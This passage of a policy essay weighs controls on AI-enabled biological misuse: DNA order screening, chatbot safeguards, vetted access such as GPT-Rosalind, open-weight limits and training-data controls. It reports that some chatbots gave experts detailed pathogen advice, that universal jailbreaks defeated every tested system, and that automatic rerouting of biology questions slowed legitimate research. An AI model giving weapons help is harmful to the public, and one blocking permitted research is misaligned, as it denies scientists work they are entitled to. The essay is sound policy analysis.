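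Some biologists think that gap offers little protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. Robots could also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and the robot succeeded in all three runs. The model made some programming errors but fixed them when given the error messages. Three runs of one routine procedure do not show that AI could automate a weapons laboratory, but they weaken the argument that AI cannot make up for a lack of manual skill.

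### How much do design tools help an expert?

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to design 16 working bacteriophages, which infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. They released a preprint in 2025, only months after the National Academies had judged that existing tools could not design a self-replicating pathogen. *Science* published the work in August 2026.

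The experiment shows that an official assessment of design tools can become outdated in less than a year. It does not show that AI could design a human pathogen, because a bacteriophage cannot infect a person and a human virus has to get past a much more complicated immune system. It is also not evidence that AI helps beginners, because specialists chose the designs and tested them in a well-equipped laboratory.

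The experiment supports both sides of the argument. Somebody still had to make the DNA, so a check on orders could have stopped it. But a design tool that can write a working genome could eventually write one that screening software does not recognise. Brian Hie, a Stanford scientist who worked on the viruses, has said that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help to treat cancer, and that the tool could also produce new toxins. A rule restricting the tool would affect both uses.

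### Safeguards on hosted models

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Anthropic did so first, in May. The companies are well placed to judge this risk because they can test versions of their models that don't refuse requests. But being unable to rule out the risk does not show that it exists, and the companies relied partly on written tests.

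The Virology Capabilities Test was a set of 322 questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Expert virologists scored 22 percent on average on the parts they took, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent. Beginners who used a model scored 28 percent. A company that looked only at its model's score would therefore have overestimated how much of the model's ability a beginner could use.

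The companies' safeguards have become harder to defeat, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak, a general way around them, in every system it tested. It also found that the strength of the safeguards varied widely between companies, depending mostly on how much effort each had put into them. This is a reasonable argument for a legal minimum, because the careful companies would already meet it.

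Ordinary users may not need a jailbreak to get information relevant to misuse. About 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting it despite the safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts what biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told *The New York Times* in April 2026. They said several chatbots had given them detailed advice on obtaining and modifying pathogens. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot gave him steps he had not thought to ask about. The company later added safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

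Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Their reply has some merit, because a frightening answer may be wrong, and in the Active Site trial plausible advice often failed in practice. But experts like Relman can recognise a good answer, and some of what they saw concerned how to carry out an attack, a kind of help that no check on DNA orders would detect.

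Even an imperfect safeguard is useful on a hosted model, because the developer can watch for repeated attempts to get around it and close the account. But safeguards also get in the way of honest users. ChinaTalk complains that its research for an article on biosecurity slowed down because Anthropic automatically sends some biology questions to a weaker model. The same precaution could seriously hinder a scientist working on a vaccine.

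### Vetted access to specialised tools

A developer can reduce this drawback by checking who the user is. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its first model built specifically for the life sciences, with partners including Amgen and Moderna. A company must pass a trusted-access review before using the model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). Anyone else can use the same add-on software for biology, but only with OpenAI's ordinary models.

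Google DeepMind is also looking at trusted access to its Gemini models and scientific tools through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. These are voluntary commercial arrangements, and the developers decide whom to trust.

Vetting users lets an approved virologist ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, and it leaves a record of who asked them. It is probably the best model-level control for specialised tools, because a model of proteins or genomes cannot detect a user's purpose. However, GPT-Rosalind is open only to qualified business customers, and a similar rule for all design tools could shut out universities and small companies. An approved scientist could also misuse the access, or someone else could obtain their password.

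AI developers and DNA suppliers have much the same problem deciding which customers to trust. A single licence accepted by both would spare a laboratory from proving its identity and purpose several times, and would spread the cost of a proper check. It would also make mistakes more serious, because a wrongly issued licence would give its holder access to both the AI models and the DNA.

### Limits on open weights

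Vetting and monitoring work only while the developer keeps the weights. AISI reports that progress in protecting open-weight models from misuse has been more limited, while the gap in ability between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. A government that wants to control the most dangerous abilities at the model level would therefore have to stop developers from publishing some weights.

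The benefit of such a ban would depend on how many other countries adopted it. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge relevant to misuse, but have much weaker safeguards, and more of them are open. If an American ban sent users to Chinese models, it would take tools away from American researchers but do very little to hinder attackers. The same objection applies to biological design tools, most of which are already at least partly open.

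A temporary limit is easier to defend. A developer could first offer a new model only on its own servers, then publish the weights after testers had measured what it could do and the makers of screening software had prepared for its designs. The ten months of private work that followed the Microsoft study show that such a delay can be useful, though it would be much less so if an equally capable open model came out elsewhere in the meantime.

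### Control of training data

Developers can leave dangerous data out of training and still publish the model's weights, which makes this approach attractive for biological tools. Bloomfield and colleagues collect evidence that it works. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, whose developers also left out viral data, was poor at predicting which mutations would help or harm a human virus.

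Retraining Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses partly reversed the effect and made the model better at identifying coronavirus variants that might evade immunity. So the data matters, but leaving it out offers limited protection while anyone can download it. These tests measured the model's predictions, not its ability to design a working virus, which may need more than the missing sequences.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore designed their five data levels mainly for data that scientists have yet to produce. Approved scientists would use the most dangerous kinds inside a "trusted research environment", sending in their software and taking away only checked results. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Britain and the United States already handle some health records in a similar way, though not for training large AI models, which would need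 much more computing power.

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Data controls could make open models safer, since an attacker could not easily retrain one without the withheld data. But they would do little about a chatbot that explains laboratory methods, because that knowledge is in textbooks and papers.

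### Which attackers each control would stop

The answer also depends on the attacker. RAND (2026) distinguishes a lone person with few resources, who may give up if they cannot get materials or information, from a well-funded group or a state, which can usually work around such barriers. A state could run an open model on its own computers and make its own DNA, so neither kind of control would stop it. For these attackers, RAND suggests raising the cost of an attack and the chance of catching them.

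To stop individuals and small groups, governments should put order checks ahead of controls on models. Order checks place few limits on science and are useful however much AI helps. Hosted models should have safeguards as well, since a refusal may stop someone before they place an order. Data controls are worth starting early because they protect only data that is not yet public. A permanent ban on open weights is the hardest measure to justify for now, because it would hinder research and foreign alternatives exist. In chemistry, safeguards on models should come first until there is a workable check on custom molecules.

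RAND's plan combines nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. The others cover monitoring how people use AI models, sharing warnings between companies and governments, tracing attacks to their source, and responding quickly to outbreaks. Sharing warnings could catch threats that separate checks miss. A chatbot company might see a suspicious series of questions and a DNA supplier might see an odd but permissible order, but neither would have enough reason to call the police without knowing what the other had seen. No company or government can build such a system alone, and RAND expects some of the safeguards to take years.
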